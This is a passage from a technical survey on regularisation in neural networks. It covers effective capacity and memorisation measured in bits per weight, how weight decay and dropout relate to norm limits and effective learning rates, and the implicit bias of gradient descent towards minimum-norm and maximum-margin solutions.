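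Their general hypothesis is that when the EMC is well below or well above n, any change that raises it lowers test error. Raising the EMC can increase test error only when it is near n. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that regularisation works by shrinking effective capacity. If the hypothesis is right, a technique that only lowered the EMC of a heavily overparameterised network would increase its test error, unless it brought the EMC into or below the critical region.

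The hypothesis is informal, since Nakkiran and colleagues do not say how far from n is far enough. The effect was strongest with wrong labels. With clean labels, test error levelled off on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of ordinary training practices such as early stopping.

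### How many examples standard training fits

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the EMC directly for a wide range of networks. They trained each network on a small set of examples. If it classified all of them correctly, they started again with new initial weights and a larger random set, and repeated this until the network failed. After a failure they tried three more random seeds. Requiring the network to classify only 98 per cent of the examples correctly made no significant difference.

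A network can also fail to fit its training data because training stopped too soon, so the researchers checked that every run had reached a minimum of the loss. The gradient had to be small, the loss had to have stopped falling for ten epochs, and the loss could not curve clearly downward in any direction. Most of their experiments used a synthetic set of 20 million images in ten classes, without data augmentation.

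The networks often fitted far fewer examples than they had weights, both with random labels and, for fully connected networks, with true labels. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had weights, presumably because they had learned enough about the images to classify many of them correctly without memorising them. They also fitted more random labels per weight than fully connected networks or vision transformers did, so their advantage does not come only from generalising better.

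If a trained network fits fewer examples than it has weights, that alone does not show that training misses functions the network can express. Yun and colleagues' construction uses at least four weights per example, so a network that fits one example for every four weights may already be close to the number the construction guarantees it can fit.

The results for optimisers are more directly relevant to implicit regularisation, the category in which Hernández-García places the effects of SGD. In Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, SGD fitted more correctly labelled examples than full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step on all the data. With random labels this advantage disappeared, but SGD's capacity was still no smaller than that of full-batch gradient descent.

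Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that SGD's advantage on true labels may come from better generalisation, since a network that has learned the pattern has less to memorise. These experiments give no evidence that SGD regularises by reducing the number of examples that training can fit. It can still count as implicit regularisation, because Hernández-García's definition does not require a smaller effective capacity. It might also restrict what the network does on other inputs, which the EMC does not measure.

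In these experiments, the EMC was reduced by weight decay and by label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, improved generalisation without reducing the EMC, even when the EMC was measured on random labels.

The best predictor of generalisation in the study was the percentage by which a network's EMC was higher with true labels than with random ones. The larger this difference, the smaller the generalisation gap, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. These correlations come from two families of networks on one data set, and they do not show that the difference causes the smaller gap.

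Measurements of effective capacity are sensitive to small choices in training. Attri and Guth compared two ways of setting the batch size and step size as the data set grew. With both fixed, a wide convolutional network memorised images of random pixels at every data set size they tried. When both grew with the data set, the same network failed to memorise a quarter or more of CIFAR-10 within 100 epochs.

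### Capacity in bits per weight

Counting examples is an imperfect measure because some examples contain more to memorise than others. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the random labels for CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, or roughly 0.1 bits per weight in the small Inception network. The experiment did not come close to showing how much such a network can store.

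Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small language models with the GPT-2 architecture can memorise. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model assigns a sequence probability p, a compression program can use the model to encode that sequence in −log₂ p bits. If training reduces this to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. Because the sequences are random and unrelated, none of this saving can come from generalisation.

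Morris and colleagues added up the bits a model stored from all its training sequences, and repeated this with larger and larger data sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. It came to about 3.6 bits per weight for models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. They define capacity for a learning algorithm, so this measures effective capacity. They note that the estimate is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

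With real text, test loss peaked when the information in the training set was close to the model's capacity, as in double descent. This may help explain why the peak is missing from studies of large language models. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training data. At 3.6 bits per weight it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, so it was trained on far more data than it could memorise.

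Most later estimates for language models are similar. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies and found about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a model with 2.2 million weights. Their estimate rose from 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 training steps to 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly. They also measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, depending on their size and on which parts of the model they were added to.

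Estimates for other networks are lower. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits for a time-series model and 1.0 for a vision model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.79 for small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to fit random labels on short sequences. They also found that memorisation time rose steeply with the share of capacity in use. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs when the data take up a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they take up half.

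Song and Ye then trained the same models on a rule-based task, division in modular arithmetic. Some models had ample capacity to memorise the training examples but learned the rule without memorising them first. This tended to happen when learning the rule took fewer epochs than memorising an equal amount of random data. Knowing that training can reach a function is therefore not enough to predict whether it will.

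The newest results suggest that effective capacity may not be a fixed number of bits per weight. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. They tuned the settings separately for each data set size and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The smallest width at which a model could memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the linear relationship between facts and weights in some earlier studies to limited tuning and short training.

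This result concerns the network's width, not its total number of weights. Each subject, relation and object has its own list of weights, whose length equals the network's width. The number of these lists grew with the number of facts, while the rest of the network grew much more slowly, roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. A 16-bit weight can store at most 16 bits, so a network could not keep memorising exponentially more random facts as it widened unless those lists, or some other part of it, grew enough to hold them.

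## Weight decay and dropout: do they remove functions from the model?

Weight decay and dropout are the standard examples of explicit regularisation. Weight decay penalises the norm of the weights, which Hernández-García says constrains what the model can represent. Dropout deactivates random units during training, which he says reduces the hypothesis set. If he is right, each technique must prevent the network from expressing at least one function that it could otherwise express.

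### A limit on the norm and a penalty on the norm

A hard limit allows only weights whose norm is at most B, a number fixed before training, whereas textbook weight decay only adds the penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss. In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a hard limit removes functions, as the definition requires, by reducing the plane H₀ to a disc of radius B. If B = 2, the model cannot represent the function with weights (1, 2), whose norm is about 2.24, whatever the training set.

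The penalty leaves the whole plane in place. On a single example with input (1, 2) and label y, the penalised loss is

½(w₁ + 2w₂ − y)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

and its minimum is at w = y/(5 + 2λ) · (1, 2). With λ = 2.5 and the label 5, the weights are (0.5, 1), half of what training gives without the penalty. With the label 50 they are (5, 10), again half. The penalty shrinks the weights but puts no ceiling on them.

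For any one training set, the penalty does match some limit on the norm of the weights. Suppose w* minimises the penalised loss, and let B be the norm of w*. Any weights with norm at most B have a penalty no larger than that of w*, so if their training loss were lower, their penalised loss would be below the minimum. Therefore w* also minimises the training loss under the limit B. But B depends on the data. With λ = 2.5, it is 1.1 when the label is 5 and 11.2 when the label is 50. The definition requires the technique itself to determine one smaller set H₁, and the penalty does not do this.

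In this model the penalty does not even reduce the set of functions that training can reach by some choice of data set. For any chosen weights w, a single example with label ‖w‖² leads gradient descent to w without the penalty. Raising that label to ‖w‖² + 2λ leads it to the same weights with the penalty, because the extra 2λ exactly offsets the shrinkage.

With other losses, a penalty can confine training to a region of weight space that is the same for every data set. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A ten-class network with all its weights at zero gives each class probability 1/10, so its loss is ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the labels are. Cross-entropy is never negative, so any weights with a lower penalised loss must satisfy λ‖w‖² < ln 10. For λ = 0.001, this keeps the norm below 48 on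 every ten-class data set.

Some optimisers produce a ceiling by a different route. Language-model developers mostly apply weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding a term to the loss:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Here η is the step size and u is the optimiser's update. For plain gradient descent this is the same as a penalty, apart from a constant factor in λ. It differs for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that direct decay gave better test accuracy than the penalty wherever the two differed. Direct decay adds no term to the loss, which is a problem for definitions of explicit regularisation that require one.

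If the size of the update u never exceeds U, the weight norm cannot grow past U/λ, because at that norm the decay removes ηU and the update can add at most ηU. Muon, a recent optimiser that normalises its updates, meets this condition. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) proves that Muon's weights stay bounded as long as η is at most 1/λ. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) cites a proof that any optimiser with bounded updates and decay applied directly to the weights corresponds to a constrained optimisation problem.

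In both cases the ceiling on weight size applies only to training. Someone could still set larger weights by hand, and the network would compute the corresponding function. Hernández-García associates implicit regularisation with functions that the network could still express but training may never find.

### What a norm limit means for the function

A deep network can express the same function with many different weights, so it is not obvious how limiting the norm of the weights affects the function. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out the exact answer for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and any number of units. They measure the size of the weights as half the sum of their squares, excluding the biases (the offsets b inside the units).

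A single unit computes a · max(0, wx + b). Its graph has one corner, where the slope changes by |a·w|. Its weight decay penalty, ½(a² + w²), is at least |a·w|, with equality when a and w have the same magnitude. For example, a = 2, w = 1 and a = 1, w = 2 can give the same ramp of slope 2, each with a penalty of 2.5. Setting a = w = √2 can give the same ramp with a penalty of 2. The smallest penalty for a ramp therefore equals the size of its slope change.

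Savarese and colleagues proved a similar result for whole functions. The smallest cost at which such networks can express f, or approximate it as closely as desired, is

max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope from left to right, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. The other term accounts for functions that are steep but hardly bend. The line 3x has no corners, but a network has to build it from two ramps facing opposite ways, and each ramp contributes 3, for a total of 6.

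A hard limit on the cost removes every function that bends too much. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 uses 2 units of cost at each corner, so a limit of 10 allows five corners and rules out six, however many units the network has. The result depends on leaving the biases out of the cost, and Savarese and colleagues note that penalising them would change it substantially. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) extended the analysis to several inputs and showed that a broad class of smooth functions has a finite cost.

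If the size of the weights is penalised rather than limited, the same formula ranks functions but excludes none. When the network has to fit a set of points exactly, joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives the lowest penalty. Other functions can sometimes match it, because a gradual turn adds the same penalty as a sharp one. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 with visibly different functions.

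How weight decay ranks functions depends on the architecture, as Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) show in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*. They define the representation cost of a function as the smallest ‖w‖² with which a given architecture can express it. Minimising the loss plus λ‖w‖² over the weights is then the same as minimising the loss plus λ times the representation cost over all the functions that the architecture can express, so weight decay removes none of them.

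A two-layer network without ReLUs can express every linear function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, whether it is fully connected or diagonal, meaning that each input has its own separate chain of weights to the output. The smallest sum of squared weights that can express a given function is 2√(β₁² + β₂²) in the fully connected network and 2(|β₁| + |β₂|) in the diagonal one. For 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 5x₁, this minimum is 10 in the fully connected network, but 14 and 10 respectively in the diagonal network. If the two functions have equal training loss, weight decay therefore favours neither in the fully connected network and favours 5x₁, which uses only one input, in the diagonal network. This is a preference bias in the older sense, and it depends on the architecture as much as on the penalty.

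### Classifiers under a norm limit

A hard limit on the size of the weights removes some real-valued functions from a model, but a classifier's prediction depends only on which score is largest or, with two classes, on the sign of a single score. In the model with two weights, the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ depends only on the direction of the weight vector. A disc of any positive radius contains every direction, so the limit removes no classifiers.

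The same holds for deep ReLU networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L:

f(x; cw) = cᴸ · f(x; w)

Multiplying every weight in an L-layer ReLU network without biases by c > 0 multiplies its outputs by cᴸ. For example, halving every weight in a three-layer network divides all its scores by eight and leaves their order unchanged. If the norm of the weights exceeds a limit B, multiplying them by B/‖w‖ therefore brings them within the limit without changing any predicted label. The same argument works with biases if the first layer's biases are multiplied by c, the second layer's by c², and so on.

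Whether a norm limit satisfies H₁ ⊊ H₀ therefore depends on whether H₀ contains score functions or rules that assign labels, which Hernández-García does not specify. The limit removes some score functions but no labelling rules, so the VC dimension stays the same. This fits the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which the small Inception network still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay on.

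A limit on the norm of the weights reduces the margins, the amounts by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest score. Small margins keep the cross-entropy loss well above zero even when the model classifies every example correctly, so training under a limit may settle on a different classifier. Because margins depend on the norm, some theoretical bounds on test error use the margin relative to the norm.

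### Normalisation and the effective learning rate

In a network with normalisation layers, a limit on the weight norm can leave even the range of possible scores unchanged. If a unit's weighted sums over a batch are 1, 2 and 3, multiplying its weights by ten turns them into 10, 20 and 30, but the values after batch normalisation are the same. This property is called scale invariance. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out that, for a layer like this, a smaller copy of the same weights computes the same function with a lower weight decay penalty, so the penalty can't favour one function over another. A hard limit on the norm doesn't remove any functions either, because the weights can be scaled down to meet it.

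Weight decay nevertheless improves these networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a residual network with batch normalisation and data augmentation on CIFAR-100, and weight decay raised its test accuracy from 73.61 to 77.73 per cent. Following van Laarhoven, they attribute this to the fact that only the direction of the weights matters, and their length controls how fast that direction changes.

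If the weights of a normalised layer double in length, the gradient halves, because a given change in the weights now turns them by only half as much. The step is half as long and the weights are twice as long, so each step turns the weights by a quarter of the previous angle. The effective learning rate, meaning the step size that matters for the direction, is therefore

η / ‖w‖²

Without weight decay, the effective learning rate η/‖w‖² keeps falling. Changing only the length of the weights does not change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights and, by Pythagoras, each gradient step makes them longer. Weight decay shortens them again. The two effects balance where ‖w‖⁴ is proportional to η/λ, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (Van Laarhoven derives the same norm but prints √(η/λ) for the rate, which does not follow from dividing η by the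 squared norm.) A larger λ therefore makes each step turn the weights through a larger angle, but it does not directly make the function simpler.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this explanation. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate in the first layer of their residual network fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs, while with weight decay it stayed roughly constant until the scheduled learning-rate reductions. Most of the benefit came from applying weight decay to the normalised layers, where it can't restrict the function, and applying it only to the final layer, the one layer without normalisation, made little difference.

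They then trained a network without weight decay and, after each epoch, rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to the length they had at the same point in a run with weight decay. Rescaling changes the size of later steps but not the network's predictions. This closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy, and adding weight decay to the final layer closed the rest. They attribute the benefit to the larger random fluctuations in the gradient that come with a higher learning rate, which earlier work had linked to better generalisation.

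Weight decay also helps some networks without normalisation, so scale invariance does not fully explain its effect. In the same study, it raised the test accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, from 83.20 to 84.87 per cent on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation or data augmentation.

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained residual networks on images with different initial learning rates, then reduced the rate to the same small value. Runs with the same weight-decay coefficient λ ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. The penalised loss therefore cannot account for the difference in test error.

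They hypothesise that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which prevents the cross-entropy loss from approaching zero while the learning rate is high. The gradients would then stay noisy, and the noise would steer SGD towards functions whose outputs respond less to small changes in the weights. In their experiments, the product ηλ mattered more than η or λ alone, and test error on Tiny-ImageNet was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005. They support the hypothesis with experiments but do not prove it.

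In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which rescales each weight matrix to its initial norm after every step. They point out that this need not remove any functions, because the normalisation layer before a matrix has a trainable gain (a learned multiplier for its outputs). Multiplying the gain by c while dividing the matrix by c leaves the output the same.

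In tests on language models with up to 1.2 billion weights, the standard optimiser, AdamW, would have needed about 10 per cent more text to match Muon with ordinary weight decay, and 20 to 30 per cent more to match Muon with Hyperball. Hyperball's hard constraint on the norm serves here to control how fast the weights change direction, although it looks like the clearest case of explicit regularisation.

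### Weight decay in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so there is little overfitting for weight decay to prevent. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights this way and found a generalisation gap close to zero even without weight decay. Weight decay still lowered the training loss, which restricting the set of functions could not do.

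To find out why, they trained the model without weight decay but changed the learning rate over time so that the effective rate matched that of the runs with weight decay. For Adam, the effective rate is roughly η/‖w‖, not η/‖w‖². The loss curves then matched throughout training. This worked only with 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format common in large training runs, the matched models diverged. In a further test with longer text passages and a higher learning rate, 16-bit runs without weight decay diverged late in training for all three random seeds, while runs with weight decay were stable.

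The paper's abstract states that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", and its conclusion softens this to "seldom". The experiments were small, and the language-model runs did not make many passes over the data.

Later work shows that the effect of weight decay depends heavily on how often the training text is repeated. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares language models of one billion weights, each trained on 96 billion tokens (word pieces). When all the text was new, removing weight decay made an ordinary model learn faster. When the model saw the same one billion tokens 96 times, removing it made both validation loss and benchmark scores much worse. *AlphaDecay* (2025), by contrast, reports that weight decay improved predictions on validation text at every model size it covers. If weight decay acts mainly through the effective learning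 rate in these runs, its benefit would depend on how well the learning rate was already tuned, which could explain such disagreements.

The usual weight decay of 0.1 is too weak when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) finds that this value does not prevent overfitting, and that results improve steadily up to 0.5, the highest value it tests. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million weights on only 100 million distinct tokens. Its validation loss was 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1, and 3.42 with a much larger weight decay and the learning rate and number of epochs tuned to go with it. Weight decay clearly reduces overfitting here, though the tuning also contributed and the result does not identify the mechanism.

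Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay in models with up to four billion weights. With 20 training tokens per weight, values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest validation loss after pretraining. With 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave a slightly lower loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but the models with the higher values did better on reasoning tasks after further training on those tasks.

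Han and colleagues also found that, among models trained with 20 tokens per weight, the gap between training and validation loss shrank steadily as weight decay rose. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point, while at 0.1 these matrices had almost full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it can use.

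The representation cost helps explain this, since each of these matrices is the product of two others. The smallest sum of squared weights that can produce such a matrix is proportional to the sum of the strengths of its independent patterns, so weight decay favours matrices with few patterns. Training with strong weight decay therefore tends to produce functions from a smaller, low-rank family, although the architecture can still express all the others.

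### Dropout in a linear model

A linear model shows what randomly switching off units does to the loss.

Let X be a table of training inputs with one row per example and one column per input variable, and let y be the list of labels. At each step, dropout keeps each entry of X with probability p, independently of the others, and sets the rest to zero. For example i, the prediction during training is

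Σⱼ δᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ wⱼ

where each δᵢⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average is p Σⱼ xᵢⱼwⱼ. Its variance is p(1 − p) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ², because each δᵢⱼ has variance p(1 − p) and they are independent. The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Adding up over the examples gives

expected loss = ‖y − pXw‖² + p(1 − p) Σⱼ ‖Xⱼ‖² wⱼ²

where Xⱼ is column j of the table. Dropout on average amounts to a penalty on the squared weights, and the penalty on each weight is proportional to the sum of squares of the input it multiplies.

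After training, the model uses every input and scales its weights by p, so the weights that make the predictions are v = pw. In terms of v, the expected loss is

‖y − Xv‖² + ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ ‖Xⱼ‖² vⱼ²

Any v can be reached by setting the training weights to v/p, so the set of functions is the same as without dropout. The value of p only sets the strength of the penalty: the factor in front of the sum is 1 at p = 0.5 and goes to zero as p approaches 1.

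On the example with input (1, 2) and label 5, dropout that keeps each input with probability p = 0.5 gives the weights (1.67, 0.83). Each input contributes 1.67, so the prediction is 3.33. As p approaches 1, the weights approach (2.5, 1.25), which fit the example exactly. Weight decay gives (1, 2) as λ goes to zero, like gradient descent from zero. The two techniques favour different functions. In these limits, the model predicts 2.5 at the new input (1, 0) with dropout and 1 with weight decay.

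With dropout, as with weight decay, training can still reach every function in the model, given a suitable data set. For any nonzero weights v₁ and v₂, the expected loss on a single example with input (1/v₁, 1/v₂) and label 2 + (1 − p)/p has its minimum at v = (v₁, v₂).

### Dropout in deep networks

Dropout does not shrink the hypothesis set, because it removes no unit permanently and the full network makes the predictions after training. The scaling by p does not restrict the full network either, because weights that are 1/p times as large during training compensate for it. Permanently deleting some units, by contrast, could remove some functions from H₀. The claim that dropout shrinks the hypothesis set probably comes from the training procedure, which uses a random sub-network for each example at each step. A network with m units that dropout can switch off has 2ᵐ possible sub-networks,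 and a sub-network can express fewer functions than the full network.

With nonlinear layers, dropout still changes the loss, although the formula for the linear model no longer holds exactly. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, divide dropout's effect into two parts. The explicit part is the difference between the expected loss with dropout and the ordinary loss. The implicit part comes from the noise in the updates, because each step uses a single random draw of which units to keep instead of the average over all draws.

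They separated the two parts by training on the average loss over k random dropout masks for each example. Averaging leaves the expected loss unchanged and cuts the variance of the dropout noise in the gradient by a factor of k. If only the expected loss mattered, the results would not depend on k. In experiments with LSTMs, an older type of language model, predictions on validation text became markedly worse as k rose. Even at k = 32, the model overfitted less than one without dropout. Adding artificial noise of the right size to training with k = 4 restored the results of ordinary dropout.

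Wei and colleagues then derived formulas for the explicit and implicit parts of dropout's effect and used them in place of dropout, matching its performance with LSTMs and transformers on standard text datasets. In their formula for the explicit part, dropout penalises how strongly the loss responds to changes in the hidden layers. The penalty is heaviest for next words that the model considers plausible but uncertain. Unlike the weight decay penalty, this penalty depends on the training data.

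They call an effect explicit if it changes the expected loss and implicit if it does not, which differs from Hernández-García's usage. By his definition, both effects are implicit regularisation, because both influence which function training returns and neither removes a function from the set the network can represent.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found one way dropout leads to simpler functions without changing the set of functions the network can represent. In their experiments, dropout tended to make the input weights of hidden units line up along a few directions. ReLU units that share a direction and a threshold act as a single unit, so the trained network behaves like a smaller one. Their theory mainly covers dropout in the last hidden layer, but their experiments also cover dropout elsewhere.

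Dropout has largely disappeared from the pretraining of large language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. The original proposal dropped half of the units. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, dropped a tenth, and the developers of the more recent LLaMA models do not report using dropout.

Liu and colleagues then tested this practice by training BERT and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion weights, for a single pass through the data with dropout rates between 0 and 0.3. The models without dropout predicted text better, scored higher on tests of grammar and answered questions better after further training. Using dropout only for the first 35 per cent of training also gave worse results than leaving it out. The researchers still used dropout when they trained the models further on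 small data sets, which they went through more than once.

Masking random input words, which resembles dropout, becomes useful again when the pretraining text repeats. Xu and colleagues trained models on each passage both as it was and with random words masked. When they added this to strong weight decay, the validation loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million distinct tokens, masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

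## Gradient descent: which of the fitting functions training reaches

Without weight decay or dropout, the loss of an overparameterised network does not distinguish between the many functions that fit the training set. Which one training reaches depends on the starting weights, how the weights encode functions, and the steps the optimiser takes.

### Networks that improved with size

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 100 pixels, and varied the number of units. They used SGD with momentum and no explicit regularisation. They modified the cross-entropy loss to reach exactly zero once the correct class won by a wide enough margin, so that they could train to zero loss.

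On MNIST, 32 units were enough to classify every training image correctly, yet test error kept falling as more units were added. On the classical view, it should have risen because the hypothesis class grew.

Test error may fall as networks grow because larger networks can express the true rule more closely. To rule this out, the researchers trained a very small network (4 units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and changed every label in the training and test data to match its predictions. Any network of at least that size can express the new rule exactly, yet test error still fell as they added units, even after they randomised 5 per cent of these labels. Batch conjugate gradient, an optimiser that uses all the data at every step, gave almost the same results as SGD, so the noise from small batches was not responsible either. Weight decay lowered test error slightly but did not change the pattern.

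Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the number of units does not control capacity in these networks and that optimisation must supply some other control. They were not certain what it was, but suggested the norm of the weights. As a model, they used a network without ReLUs, which multiplies two matrices. A designer can limit such a network through the number of hidden units, which caps the rank of the product, or through the norm of the two matrices, with any number of units. If training favours a small norm, extra units can help, because a larger network may fit the same data with smaller weights. The experiments are strong evidence against size as the control, but they do not test the norm explanation, which has been proved for linear models.

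### Why gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights

Take a linear model f(x) = w·x with more weights than examples, and suppose that the n training inputs are linearly independent, so that some weights fit every label. The loss and its gradient are

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Whatever w is, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If training starts from zero, the weights therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs after any number of steps. Suppose training converges to weights ŵ that fit every example, and let v be any other weights that do so. For each training input,

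(v − ŵ)·xᵢ = yᵢ − yᵢ = 0

so v − ŵ is at right angles to every training input. It is then also at right angles to ŵ, which is a sum of them, and Pythagoras gives

‖v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v − ŵ‖²

Every other interpolating solution has a larger norm than ŵ, so ŵ is the minimum-norm solution. The proof also covers SGD, because the gradient on a batch is also a weighted sum of training inputs. If training starts from nonzero weights, the same argument shows that it ends at the interpolating solution closest to those weights, as in the two-weight example.

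With the inputs fixed, the reachable set is the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span, while H₀ has as many dimensions as there are weights. This determines which function training returns, but that function may still be a poor one. If the labels come from true weights w*, the minimum-norm solution ŵ is the part of w* that lies in the span of the inputs. When the inputs point in random directions, ŵ has on average n/d of the squared length of w*, where d is the number of weights. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, that is about a tenth. The minimum-norm solution does much better when the inputs vary mostly along the directions that matter for the labels.

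The result is also specific to gradient descent. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) prove the same fact for matrices in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, and note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, might end elsewhere. On the example with input (1, 2) and label 5, coordinate descent that always changes the weight with the largest gradient would only move w₂ and would stop at (0, 2.5), whereas gradient descent stops at (1, 2).

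### Classifiers and the largest margin

Minimum norm cannot describe the solution that gradient descent reaches for classifiers trained on cross-entropy. If some weights w classify every training example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow for as long as training continues. With two classes, the predicted label still depends only on the direction of w.

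Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the limit is the direction of

ŵ = the shortest w with yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example i

These weights give the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The theorem needs a linear model, data that some linear classifier separates perfectly, a loss with an exponential tail (such as cross-entropy) and a step size below a threshold set by the data. It holds from any starting point. The weights behave like

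w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

after t steps, where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. As the weights grow, an example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so in the end only the nearest examples matter.

A small case shows the mechanism and its speed. Let two examples with label +1 have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let the loss be e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). With very small steps from zero, the weights at training time t are

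w₁ = ln(1 + t), w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

The maximum-margin direction is (1, ½), where w₂/w₁ = 0.5. At t = 100 the loss is 0.012 and the ratio is 0.65. At t = 1,000,000 the loss is about a millionth, but the ratio is still 0.55. In general the loss falls like 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls like 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why classifiers can keep improving long after they stop making training errors.

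For fixed inputs and separable labels, gradient descent tends towards a single classifier, whereas a hard limit on the norm excludes no classifier. Which classifier training reaches again depends on the optimiser. Coordinate descent maximises a margin measured in a different norm, and Soudry and colleagues stress that Adam also changes which classifier training favours.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes maximum margin in classification as the counterpart of minimum norm in regression. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds guarantee a small test error for classifiers with a large margin. This guarantee is useful only if the data allow a large margin.

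In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, such as ReLU networks without biases. *Position* (2026) cites their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, kept growing after the network had fitted the training set. For deep networks, the limit is a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not have the largest margin.

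### The same functions with different weights

In the linear model, gradient descent updates the function's coefficients directly. A deeper network expresses those coefficients as products of weights, which changes the function that training reaches even if the set of functions the network can represent stays the same.

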